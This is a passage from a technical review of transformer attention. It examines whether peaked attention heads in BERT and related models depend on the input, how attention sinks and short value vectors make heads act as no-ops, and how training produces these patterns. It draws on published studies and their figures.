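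How well a head's attention matches grammar is an unreliable guide to whether that attention depends on content. The previous-token head puts 42% of its attention between grammatically linked words, the highest share of all 144 heads. It reaches this share just by attending to the previous word, because 42% of adjacent word pairs in the corpus are grammatically linked.

Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token, as in their entropy calculations, which limits what these results show about peaks. In some heads, that token receives more than 97% of the attention. Suppose a head always gives 0.97 of its attention to the first token and the remaining 0.03 to a different token in each sentence. Its variability over many sentences is close to 1 if the first token is excluded, but about 0.03 if it is included. The exclusion matters most in later layers, because heads in the initial layers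 give the first token little attention. In later layers, a high variability may therefore describe only a small part of a head's attention, while the main peak stays in place.

### Heads that look alike from sentence to sentence

Mareček and Rosa report that a given head in their translation encoders typically shows the same attention pattern in every sentence. Nearly all the heads they examined were sharply peaked, so this comes closest to a direct statement that peaked encoder heads are constant across inputs. They judged consistency by eye from a small sample of plots and did not calculate a score for it. They could not identify a pattern in about a fifth of the heads.

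"The same pattern" here means the same kind of shape. A head that forms short vertical bars in one sentence also forms them in the next, but the bars can begin and end at different words. Mareček and Rosa thought the bars resembled phrases and tested this by building sentence trees from them. They kept only the largest weight in each row, treated each run of tokens with the same target as a candidate phrase, and combined the candidates from all heads into a tree.

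On 1,000 German sentences, the trees built from the German-to-French encoder's attention scored 43.6% on F1 when compared with those of a standard parser. A balanced binary tree, the best baseline, scored 34.8%. The shape of a balanced tree depends only on the length of the sentence. If every head produced one fixed matrix for each sentence length, the trees built from attention would depend only on length too. The difference of nearly nine points therefore suggests that the peaks move with the phrases, although some fixed tree other than the balanced one might have scored higher.

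### Code models given random tokens

A more drastic comparison replaces the text with random tokens. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) did this with StarCoder2, a family of decoders for program code with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Most of their inputs were Java files in which the model had to fill in a missing piece, such as a variable name, a number or a closing bracket. For the noise task, they drew tokens uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary.

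They treated each 256-by-256 matrix of attention weights as an image, and took logarithms of the weights so that the few tokens that receive most of the attention would not dominate the training. They then trained a vision model to reconstruct matrices with half of their area hidden, and used its internal summary of each matrix to describe the pattern. For each head, they sorted about 110,000 matrices from 11 tasks into clusters of similar patterns.

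Katzy and colleagues show five matrices produced by noise, which have few discernible structures. One closely resembles a pattern with diagonal lines that also occurs on real code. None has the squares with strong diagonals that several heads form on real code, and the researchers suggest that such squares may be a sign of meaningful computation. The evidence is weak because it is only a visual comparison of a handful of matrices.

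Random tokens remove the token frequencies of real code as well as its meaning. Semicolons and brackets are common there, but a uniform draw makes a semicolon no more likely than the rarest token in the vocabulary. A head that always attends to semicolons would therefore usually have none to attend to. A pattern that persists on random tokens probably depends on position, but one that disappears could depend on either token type or content.

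The number of clusters per head is another measure of how constant a head is across inputs. Most heads in the 3-billion-parameter model have only a few clusters. Heads in the 7-billion-parameter model are much more varied, particularly in later layers, and the largest model has fewer highly varied heads than the 7-billion-parameter model. A cluster can group matrices whose lines lie in different places, so a head with a single cluster has a stable shape but not necessarily a stable matrix.

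Some of the variation between clusters is related to whether the model predicts correctly. A classifier that received only each head's cluster predicted whether the model's next token was correct with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would give 50%. Katzy and colleagues then set the output of the most informative heads to zero. On 2,000 line-ending predictions, half of them originally wrong, removing a few heads from the largest model raised the number of correct predictions by up to 271, but removing too many left none correct. Heads whose patterns vary with the input can therefore improve or worsen the model's predictions.

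### Where the stable heads are, and what they look like

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed profile of heads that change little. They wanted to find heads whose attention they could freeze during training to save computation, with a small loss of accuracy. They ranked the 144 heads of a 124-million-parameter decoder by variance and examined the 36 with the lowest variance in three training runs.

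Between 21 and 24 of the 36 low-variance heads were in the first four layers, where an even distribution would put 12. Early layers contain many diffuse heads, so Li and colleagues compared the 36 with other heads weighted to match their distribution across layers. Even with this weighting, the low-variance heads were more diffuse. Their normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even spread, averaged 0.837, compared with 0.678 for the others. The most recent 64 tokens received 19.0% of their attention, compared with 40.7% for the other heads.

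These inputs were 4,096 tokens long. For a token at position 3,000, a normalised entropy of 0.837 is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 810 tokens, and 0.678 to about 230. Neither group of heads is peaked on average. The low-variance heads give the first token 0.023% of their attention, less than an even share, so the first token is not an attention sink for them.

Part of this result follows from the choice of measure. Across the 118 heads that a positional pattern fitted well, variance and normalised entropy had a rank correlation of −0.798, as one would expect if diffuse heads score low almost automatically. After controlling for entropy and layer, variance still had a correlation of 0.543 with the immediate harm from replacing a head with a fixed pattern, so it contains some information beyond entropy about whether a head needs to adapt to the text. Variance also counts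 a head as variable if it follows punctuation whose position changes between texts, which may exclude heads in the upper layers from the low-variance group even if their rule never changes.

Image models show a similar division by depth. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined encoders that split an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* They ran a model with 12 layers of 12 heads on 1,000 images, kept the largest 1% of the weights between patches in each attention matrix, and grouped the matrices by similarity. If a head's matrices from all the images fall into one isolated group, the head does the same thing for every image.

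Heads that attend the same way whatever the input are mostly in the lower layers. For instance, four heads in the second layer each attend to the neighboring patch in one direction (right, below, left or above). In higher layers, a single head's attention matrices are dissimilar from image to image. Several patches may attend to the same few patches, such as those showing a cat's face, which produces vertical stripes in the matrix whose position depends on the image.

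A vertical stripe in these vision models therefore shows that attention depends on content, the opposite of what many researchers take it to mean in BERT. The meaning differs because BERT's stripes fall on separators and punctuation, which occur in almost every text, while images have no equivalent patch. The vision study analysed attention to the classification token separately, so its stripes between patches are weak evidence about stripes on special tokens. But they do show that a vertical stripe alone is not evidence that a head attends the same way across inputs.

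### BERT heads that track grammar

For BERT, the best evidence that a head's attention pattern changes with the text comes from heads whose attention matches grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on newspaper text annotated for grammar. For each head, they took the word with the largest weight as the prediction, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP], and counted how often it was correct. They compared this accuracy with that of the best fixed-offset rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

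The best offset is a useful baseline because a head whose largest weight depends only on distance can match it but not do better. The table shows some of the results, naming each head by its layer and its number within the layer.

| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the" in "the price") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
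| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was" in "was sold") | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive and noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Heads 8-10 and 8-11 exceed their baselines by more than 40 percentage points, so where their attention peaks must depend on the sentence. For nouns that modify nouns, always choosing the next word is almost as accurate as the head's 70.4%, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that the head's attention depends on the sentence. No single head tracks grammar in general. Head 5-4 links a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention with 65% accuracy, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention.

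A head's attention can be constant for some tokens and vary for others. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. A measure that averages over all rows could miss this difference. Suppose that the rows in which direct objects attend to their verbs make up five of 100, and that these change completely between two texts while the other 95 stay the same. The KL measure for the whole matrix is then only 0.035 nats.

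This evidence applies mainly to the middle of the model. The best heads that Clark and colleagues list are all in layers 4 to 9, and only one head in the table, 9-6, is in the upper layers (9 to 12). They report only the best head for each relation, so heads in higher layers may also track grammar, but their results do not show that the peaks in BERT's last three layers follow grammar.

### How far peaks and constancy go together

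A peak says little about whether a head behaves the same way whatever the text, since some of GPT-2's peaked heads depend only on position and others on the text. If anything, constancy tends to go with diffuse attention in early layers in the variance results for decoders, though the measure exaggerates that association. Depth is a somewhat better guide, since heads that depend on position are more common near the input in GPT-2, the small decoder that Li and colleagues trained, and the vision model.

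This appears to conflict with the claim that the peaks in BERT's upper layers are independent of the input. Both can be true if those peaks follow a rule about token type, because position-based measures would group such heads with the ones that depend on content. This problem does not arise for [CLS], which is always the first token, so its type determines its position.

None of these studies calculated how much BERT's own heads change across inputs. Adding up each head's attention weights by token type and comparing the totals across inputs with KL divergence would test the claim for the upper layers directly. The measure would have to treat different kinds of attending token separately, because in a head like 8-10 most tokens can attend mainly to [SEP] while the attention from the rest still depends on the sentence.

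## How much a heavily attended token contributes to the output

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token's effect on the output depends on the length of that vector as well as the weight. When every token gives [SEP] nearly all of its attention, the attention matrix shows the same vertical stripe whether the value vector of [SEP] is short or long. If the vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to any token. If it is long, the head adds the same large vector to every token.

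### Weight times length

Before a layer adds a head's output to a token, it multiplies that output by part of the layer's output matrix. Let $f(x_j)$ be the value vector of token $j$ after this multiplication. The head then adds to token $i$ the vector

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

and the contribution of token $j$ has length $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$.

Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], whose transformed vector is (0.5, 0), and 0.1 to "dogs", whose transformed vector is (0, 10). The head adds

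$$0.9\,(0.5,\,0)+0.1\,(0,\,10)=(0.45,\;1.00)$$

so [SEP] has nine times the weight of "dogs" but contributes less than half as much. The example also shows that a weight of 0.9 on a very short vector does not make a head idle, because the remaining 0.1 can still carry something.

Vector lengths can be this uneven in BERT. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured them in pre-trained BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia texts that Clark and colleagues had used. The lengths vary most relative to their average in head 4 of layer 2, where they range from 0.96 to 12.66. The shortest vector would contribute 0.86 with a weight of 0.9, less than the 1.27 that the longest would contribute with a weight of only 0.1.

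The vectors' lengths vary less in most heads. On average, their standard deviation is 22% of their mean. But the figure could be this low even if the [SEP] vectors were very short, because a text of 122 tokens contains only two of them. If both had length 0 and all the other vectors had equal lengths, the standard deviation would be only 13% of the mean.

The residual connection further reduces a head's effect, because the token's existing vector has an average length of about 20 in BERT-base. The head in the example adds a vector of length 1.1, about 5% of that.

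### The no-op hypothesis

One explanation Clark and colleagues considered for the attention [SEP] receives is that it gathers information about its segment, which other tokens then read. In that case [SEP] should attend broadly over the segment, but in the heads where it receives this attention, it gives more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP]. This is good evidence that [SEP] doesn't gather information in those heads, but it doesn't rule out that [SEP] picks up information in the lowest layers, where it receives less attention, and carries it upwards through the residual connection.

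"What Does BERT Look At?" favors the explanation that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, which lets a head add almost nothing when its function does not apply to a token. In head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns attend mostly to [SEP], as this explanation predicts.

To test whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's output, "What Does BERT Look At?" calculates how strongly the masked-word loss, which measures error in BERT's main training task, responds to a small change in each attention weight. The gradient for attention to [SEP] is very small from layer 5 onwards, the same layer where this attention becomes high.

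### What a small gradient leaves open

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output for token $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i\cdot v_j$$

A heavily attended token contributes little to the output if its value vector $v_j$ is short, or if the vector points in a direction that hardly affects the loss. Either case would fit the no-op hypothesis, so the result supports it.

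However, the gradient doesn't account for the size of the weight. To a first approximation, removing a token's contribution changes the loss by the weight times the gradient. Suppose [SEP] has a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of 0.05, and some word has a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 1. Removing [SEP] then changes the loss by about 0.045, and removing the word changes it by about 0.01, although the gradient for [SEP] is 20 times smaller.

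The formula also treats each weight as if it could change alone, but under the softmax, attention taken from [SEP] must go to another token. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ of attention from [SEP] to token $k$ changes the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\; g_i\cdot\left(v_k-v_{\text{SEP}}\right)$$

If $v_{\text{SEP}}$ is near zero, moving a small attention weight $\varepsilon$ from [SEP] to token $k$ changes the loss by about $\varepsilon\, g_i\cdot v_k$, which can be large. A small gradient for [SEP] therefore suggests that deleting its value vector would do little harm, but not that the head could attend elsewhere just as well.

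### The value vectors of separators and punctuation

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing each attention weight, $\alpha_{ij}$, with the length of the vector it multiplies, $\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops receive large weights, but their contributions, measured by $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, are generally small. The researchers used rank correlations to measure how far weight and length offset each other.

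| Type of token | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Heads that attend more to [SEP] tend to have shorter vectors for it, as one would expect if attention to [SEP] is a no-op. The evidence is weaker for punctuation, where a correlation of −0.25 leaves most of the variation in vector length unexplained. BERT's deepest heads attend most to commas and full stops. The correlations also pool all 12 layers, so they do not show whether short vectors offset high attention more or less near the output.

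Rarer tokens tend to have longer transformed vectors, even when separators are excluded. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length is 0.75 across all tokens and 0.69 without special tokens and punctuation. Attention weights have almost no relation to frequency (0.06). The full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent entries in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, while [SEP] ranks 28th and [CLS] 50th. The vectors of these tokens may therefore be short largely because the tokens are common, which would reduce the effect of a stripe of attention to full stops whether or not the head is performing a no-op.

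An experiment on translation gives some independent reason to trust weighted vector lengths over attention weights alone. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models and used the attention from the decoder to the source sentence to guess which German word each English word translates. In the best layer, the error rate against human annotations was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with weighted lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. The weights were often largest on the end-of-sentence marker, whose vectors are short.

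The length of a contribution is also an imperfect measure of its importance, because two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a later layer can amplify a short one. A long contribution may also be the same for every text and so carry no information about any particular one.

### One stripe, two computations

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, used vector lengths to distinguish two kinds of sink in vision encoders. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero. What they call a broadcast sink has a value vector of normal length, and the head adds multiples of one shared vector to many tokens.

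They also proved how short the vector must be for a no-op. If a head gives a sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, adds a vector no longer than $\delta$, and has no value vector longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink receives an attention weight of 0.9, the longest value vector has length 10, and the output has length at most 0.5, then the sink's value vector can have length at most 1.67. This bound tightens as the weight approaches 1, because less attention is left for other value vectors to cancel the sink's contribution.

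DINOv2-G, a large pre-trained vision encoder, has both kinds of sink. Sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length cluster in the early and middle layers. In deeper layers, most sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and add nearly the same vector, up to scale, to every token, so the stripes there are mostly not no-ops.

Interventions supported the distinction between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the final image representations, but removing the attention to it disrupted them, as the softmax argument predicts. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the representations.

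The vision result may not carry over to BERT, because the deep sinks in the vision models are image patches rather than separators. But it shows that a deep stripe in an encoder can transmit a sizeable vector. The evidence for short vectors in BERT is strongest for [SEP], which dominates the middle layers. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, lists BERT among the models in which researchers have confirmed that sink tokens have small value outputs, but notes that how the vectors become short is still unclear.

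### Idle heads in decoders

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic count of idle heads, using 14 decoder models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They scored every head in 12 ways, based on its attention weights, value vectors or output. For each input, they then chose the heads with the lowest activity and set their outputs to zero. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, within 1% of the original.

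The most reliable sign of an idle head was a short average output compared with other heads in its layer. Scoring heads this way ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. A score based on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the idle heads, partly because a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still produce almost nothing if all of their value vectors are short. Peaked attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to be idle.

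A head can also be idle on some inputs and active on others. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, a 2026 paper, describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends in varied ways to computer code but puts its attention on the first token when the input is Wikipedia text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which zeroing a head that was dormant on Wikipedia text left the loss on that text unchanged. The peak in such a head always has the same target, but whether it appears depends on the text. BERT's head 8-10 does something similar within a single sentence.

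Other results from decoders also suggest that redirecting a sink's attention does more harm than deleting its value. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that zeroing the first token's value vector in heads that give it more than 0.75 of their attention leaves performance about the same or slightly better. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the tested layers of Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the most recent 64 tokens does more damage than switching the head off. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may need its start token even when many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

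The 12% figure applies to decoders tested on one benchmark. These results don't include a figure for BERT, whose upper layers could have a higher or lower share of idle heads.

### How much context a whole layer adds

Even a head with a substantial output competes with the vector that the residual connection carries past it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the balance between the two. They split each token's vector after attention, residual connection and normalisation into a part that comes from other tokens, $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}$, and a part that comes from the token itself, $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}$. The split is exact apart from a constant that belongs to neither part. The context-mixing ratio is

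$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\rVert+\lVert\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The average falls steeply as the measure takes in more of the layer.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weighted value vectors and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
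| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by attention weights alone, nearly all of a token's output in BERT-base comes from other tokens. When the whole attention block is included, the vector contributed by other tokens is on average less than a quarter as long as the one contributed by the token itself. Abnar and Zuidema had assumed equal contributions in their method for tracing attention through the layers. The ratio is consistently low across training runs, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points over 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random seeds.

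The ratio tends to fall with depth, with a rank correlation of −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base's middle and deep layers, it is about 15% to 20% for tokens overall. These layers therefore mostly preserve each token's existing representation, but they still add some context, even where more than half of the attention goes to [SEP].

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the low mixing ratio partly to large weights on short vectors and partly to the value and output matrices, which in BERT-base shrink a random vector to about 0.88 of its length. The matrices cannot be the whole explanation, because in RoBERTa-base they lengthen a random vector by a factor of 1.30, yet the model's mixing ratio is lower than BERT's. Averaging within a head may also lower the ratio, because the average of many dissimilar vectors is short even if none of them is.

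### Where the mixing survives

Individual tokens vary widely around the average, with ratios from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Masked tokens take in more context than others, with ratios of 19% to 30% in the middle and deep layers. This fits the training task, since most unmasked words are already correct and the model only has to pass them through.

[CLS] is another exception. In BERT-base, its mixing ratio peaks in one of the last two layers, which fits the broad attention from [CLS] that Clark and colleagues found in the last layer. In RoBERTa, which was trained without next-sentence prediction, the corresponding token's ratio peaks in the first layer. The training task may not fully explain this difference, because BERT-large was trained with next-sentence prediction and its ratio for [CLS] also peaks in the first layer, although its later layers still mix a fair amount of context into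 [CLS].

These ratios combine all the heads in a layer, so they do not show which heads supply the context. In BERT, the most likely candidates are heads with a known grammatical function, such as 8-10 and 9-6, on the tokens where that function applies. In the decoder Mistral-7B, this role is spread fairly widely across the heads. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, a third of the heads carry half of the attention that does not go to sinks.

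### From the upper layers back to the input words

A small amount of mixing in each layer adds up over 12 layers. If every layer kept 81.2% of a token's own share and replaced the rest with context, 19% would remain after eight layers and 8% after twelve. This is only a rough illustration, because vector lengths do not add like percentages and the calculation ignores the feed-forward networks. Still, a vector in layer 10 at the position of "dogs" may contain a good deal from the rest of the sentence, so a head that attends to that position may also take in information from other words.

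In *Telling BERT's full story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer measured the resulting mismatch. They ran pre-trained BERT-base on 1,800 sentence pairs of at most 64 tokens and calculated how strongly each head's output responds to changes in each token's vector:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial o_i/\partial x_j\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial o_i/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

When $x_j$ is the vector entering the head's own layer, these shares closely match the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When $x_j$ is the word's original input vector, the correlation falls with depth. After four layers it is below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median is below 0.25. A peak in layers 9 to 12 is therefore weak evidence of which input words influence the head's output.

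Attention also differs from influence in its direction. Heads in the lower layers attend mostly to earlier tokens and heads in the upper layers mostly to later ones, but after layer 4 the influence of the input words is split much more evenly between earlier and later words. The later tokens already contain information from the earlier ones.

The close match within a layer is less informative than it looks. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative of $o_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $\alpha_{ij}$ times the head's value matrix. That matrix is the same for every token, so it cancels, and $C_{ij}$ equals $\alpha_{ij}$ regardless of the length of the value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues make the same general objection, that gradients with respect to the input ignore the size of the vectors.

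This matters for [SEP], about which the two studies disagree. *Telling BERT's full story* interprets [SEP] as a store of general context, because heads that attend to it respond to words from across the whole input. Under the no-op hypothesis, those heads collect almost nothing. The gradients show that the [SEP] vector depends on the rest of the text, and the lengths show that heads take little from that vector. Both findings can be true, because a vector can depend on every word of a text and still be too short to have much effect on the tokens that attend to it.

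## Whether training produces the peaks, and by what mechanism

Attention in an untrained network is close to uniform, so training is the obvious source of any sharp peak. Checkpoints from an encoder's training support this, but they do not explain why so many of the peaks fall on separators and punctuation. Mechanisms have been proposed, but much of the evidence for them comes from decoders.

### Before and after training

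The most direct evidence on encoders comes from Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. They took one model from MultiBERT, a family of BERT reproductions with published snapshots from throughout pre-training, ran its snapshots on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, and averaged the attention entropy within each layer. This average fell in every layer during training.

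They also found that attention in the first layers stays sharper than in the last ones. This seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues' finding that BERT's broadest heads are near the input. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because a layer can contain the broadest heads and still have a lower average entropy. For example, six heads at 0.5 nats and six at 4 nats average 2.25 nats, less than twelve heads at 3 nats each. But Clark and colleagues found especially high entropies in the first layer, so the two models may really differ there. Training sharpens the upper layers, but in MultiBERT it does not make them the sharpest.

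For decoders, the appendix of *Value Residual Learning* compares a randomly initialised model of 468 million parameters with the trained models Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. Only the trained models concentrate their attention. Trained models of the same 468-million size also do so, increasingly with depth. The measure is the entropy of the average attention that each token receives, so it detects stripes and misses diagonals: a previous-token head gives nearly every token the same total. (The appendix describes higher entropy as more clustering, but its formula implies the opposite.)

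A decoder's causal mask creates a slight imbalance toward early tokens even when attention is uniform. The first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third token's, and so on. Over 128 tokens, this averages 4.2%, more than five times an even share. An encoder with uniform attention has no such imbalance, so masking does not contribute to a stripe in BERT.

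### Grammar in trained and random attention

Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to find each word's parent in a sentence's grammatical tree (for example, a direct object's parent is the verb) from BERT's attention weights and fixed word vectors. For comparison, they repeated this with a BERT that had random weights except for its pre-trained word and position embeddings.

| Input to the probe | Words given the right parent |
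|---|---|
| Trained attention and word vectors | 77% |
| Trained attention alone | 61% |
| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58% |
| Random-weight attention and word vectors | 30% |
| No probe: always choose the next word | 26% |

The low score for random weights is what near-uniform attention would produce. The probe multiplies each head's weight by a number that depends on both words. For word $j$ and candidate parent $i$, with word vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$, constant weights of $1/n$ reduce the probe's score to

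$$\frac{1}{n}\left(a\cdot v_i + b\cdot v_j\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the probe turns scores into probabilities. The probe can then learn that verbs are often parents, but not which verb belongs to which noun.

Training therefore puts grammatical information into BERT's attention. But the experiment doesn't measure peakedness, and a head that always attends to [SEP] would contribute little to the probe's success.

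### What fine-tuning changes

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, compared the attention of BERT-large before and after fine-tuning on sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks. They measured the change in each of the 24 layers by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and fine-tuned attention rows, averaged over tokens and heads. Attention barely changed in the low and middle layers but changed a great deal in the last layers. Kovaleva and colleagues had found much the same in BERT-base.

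The random seed also affects attention more near the output. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two models per task with different seeds. On the two larger datasets, the models' attention was nearly the same in the low and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. On the small paraphrase dataset, it began to diverge at about layer 9.

A peak that moves from one token to another produces a large divergence without changing the entropy, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning sharpens attention in the last layers, flattens it or moves its peaks. They do make it unlikely that fine-tuning creates the stripes in the middle layers, which Clark and colleagues had found in a model without any fine-tuning.

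### What the training objective changes

The best comparison of training objectives uses vision transformers. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) examined models with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, trained in six ways. They averaged each head's attention over 5,000 images.

In the middle and late layers, the results depended on the objective:

- Two models trained with labels or image captions had what the researchers call sparse repeating patterns. Attention fell on a few scattered positions with no apparent spatial meaning, and the same positions recurred across heads and layers.
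- Two models trained to recognise different views of the same image attended to the main object. Their averages were blobs in the centre, where photographers tend to place their subjects.
- Two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images had more varied attention, spread over more of the image.

The scattered positions stand out in an average over 5,000 images, so they must recur in many of them. They are therefore the clearest sign in these models of learned peaks whose positions don't depend on the input. Attention in the same layers also matched the outlines of foreground objects less well, although feature quality kept improving. Walmer and colleagues suggest that scene analysis is complete by these layers, which instead help form the final decision.

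Their comparison doesn't apply directly to BERT. Reconstructing hidden patches is the closest visual counterpart to predicting masked words, but the reconstruction models were the ones whose attention did not focus on a few fixed targets. One possible reason for this difference from BERT is that images contain nothing like [SEP]. The models also differ in training data, so the objective may not account for every difference between them.

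### Learned patterns that change with the image

Attention can also be learned and useful without being constant. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) transfers attention patterns from a teacher model, pre-trained to reconstruct images, to a randomly initialised student. The student has to learn everything else while training to classify ImageNet photographs. In the copying version, the student uses the teacher's attention weights directly. In the distillation version, it computes its own attention weights and is penalised during training when they differ from the teacher's.

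| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0% |
| Copying a pre-trained teacher's attention | 85.1% |
| Distilling a pre-trained teacher's attention | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the pre-trained weights | 85.7% |
| Copying an untrained teacher's attention | 72.7% |
| Distilling an untrained teacher's attention | 76.3% |

Copying the teacher's attention recovered 78% of the benefit of pre-training, and distillation recovered all of it. The student's internal representations differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as those of a model trained from scratch did, so the student did not simply rebuild the teacher's features. Copying an untrained teacher's attention was worse than using no teacher, so the benefit comes from what the teacher learned.

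The teacher computes new attention weights for every image, even when the student is being tested. The student therefore receives a learned rule for directing attention, applied to each image separately, so these results don't show that a fixed pattern would be enough.

Copying attention from the teacher's last layers helped the student more than copying it from the first layers, and the gain levelled off at about the last 15 of 24 layers. This suggests that, at least in these models, attention in the upper layers carries information that a student has trouble learning on its own. The benefit also depends on the pre-training data. When the teacher was pre-trained on COCO, a different image collection, copying its attention reached only 83.1%, while fine-tuning its weights reached 85.2%.

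### Softmax has to spend its weight

The no-op hypothesis also offers a possible reason why training produces peaks. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute must still put its attention somewhere that has little effect on the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* gives this as the standard explanation for BERT's attention to special tokens.

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) developed the argument for BERT. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a head can bring the weight on the other tokens close to zero only by pushing its scores further apart. In a row of 128 tokens, one token's score must lead the others by about 7 to get a weight of 0.9, by 9.4 for 0.99 and by 11.8 for 0.999. Each further tenfold reduction in the weight left for the other tokens adds about 2.3 to the lead, without limit. The paper argues that this pressure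 produces extreme values elsewhere in the network. When the researchers pre-trained models, including BERT, with a softmax that can reach exact zeros or with a gate that can shut off a head's output, the extreme values became much smaller. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from an intervention on an encoder.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* isolates the same pressure in a toy task where a model must act at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. The paper proves that any softmax model with low loss on this task must have a strong sink at the non-trigger positions. In a trained single-layer model, every non-trigger position gave nearly all its attention to the first token, with negligible variation over 1,000 examples. A model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and whose weights needn't sum to 1, did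 the task about equally well without a sink.

The need for a head to do nothing is built into the task, so the results can't show how often that need arises in real models. They do show that training can arrive at a peak with a constant target as a solution, even though such a peak carries no information about the content of the text.

### Frequent tokens and outlier dimensions

The softmax argument explains why a head needs a target but not how the model marks one. Outlier dimensions may be involved. These are a few of the 768 numbers in each BERT token vector that are unusually large in layer after layer. *BERT Busters* (2021) identifies them in six BERT-family models and finds that they emerge early in training.

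Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied the two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381. Disabling both, by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero, reduced accuracy on the inference task MNLI from 84.5% to 58.4%, whereas disabling two random dimensions had no effect. However, the model recovers if the dimensions are disabled before fine-tuning, so it can work without them.

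For every token in a set of Wikipedia texts, they compared the token's value in an outlier dimension with the average attention it received from each head. The two were correlated, more strongly when special tokens were included. RoBERTa behaved similarly. The algebra of attention makes such a link plausible. A token with value $m_j$ in dimension $d$ adds $m_j w_d$ to its key, where $w_d$ is that dimension's column in the key matrix, and so adds

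$$m_j\,(q_i\cdot w_d)$$

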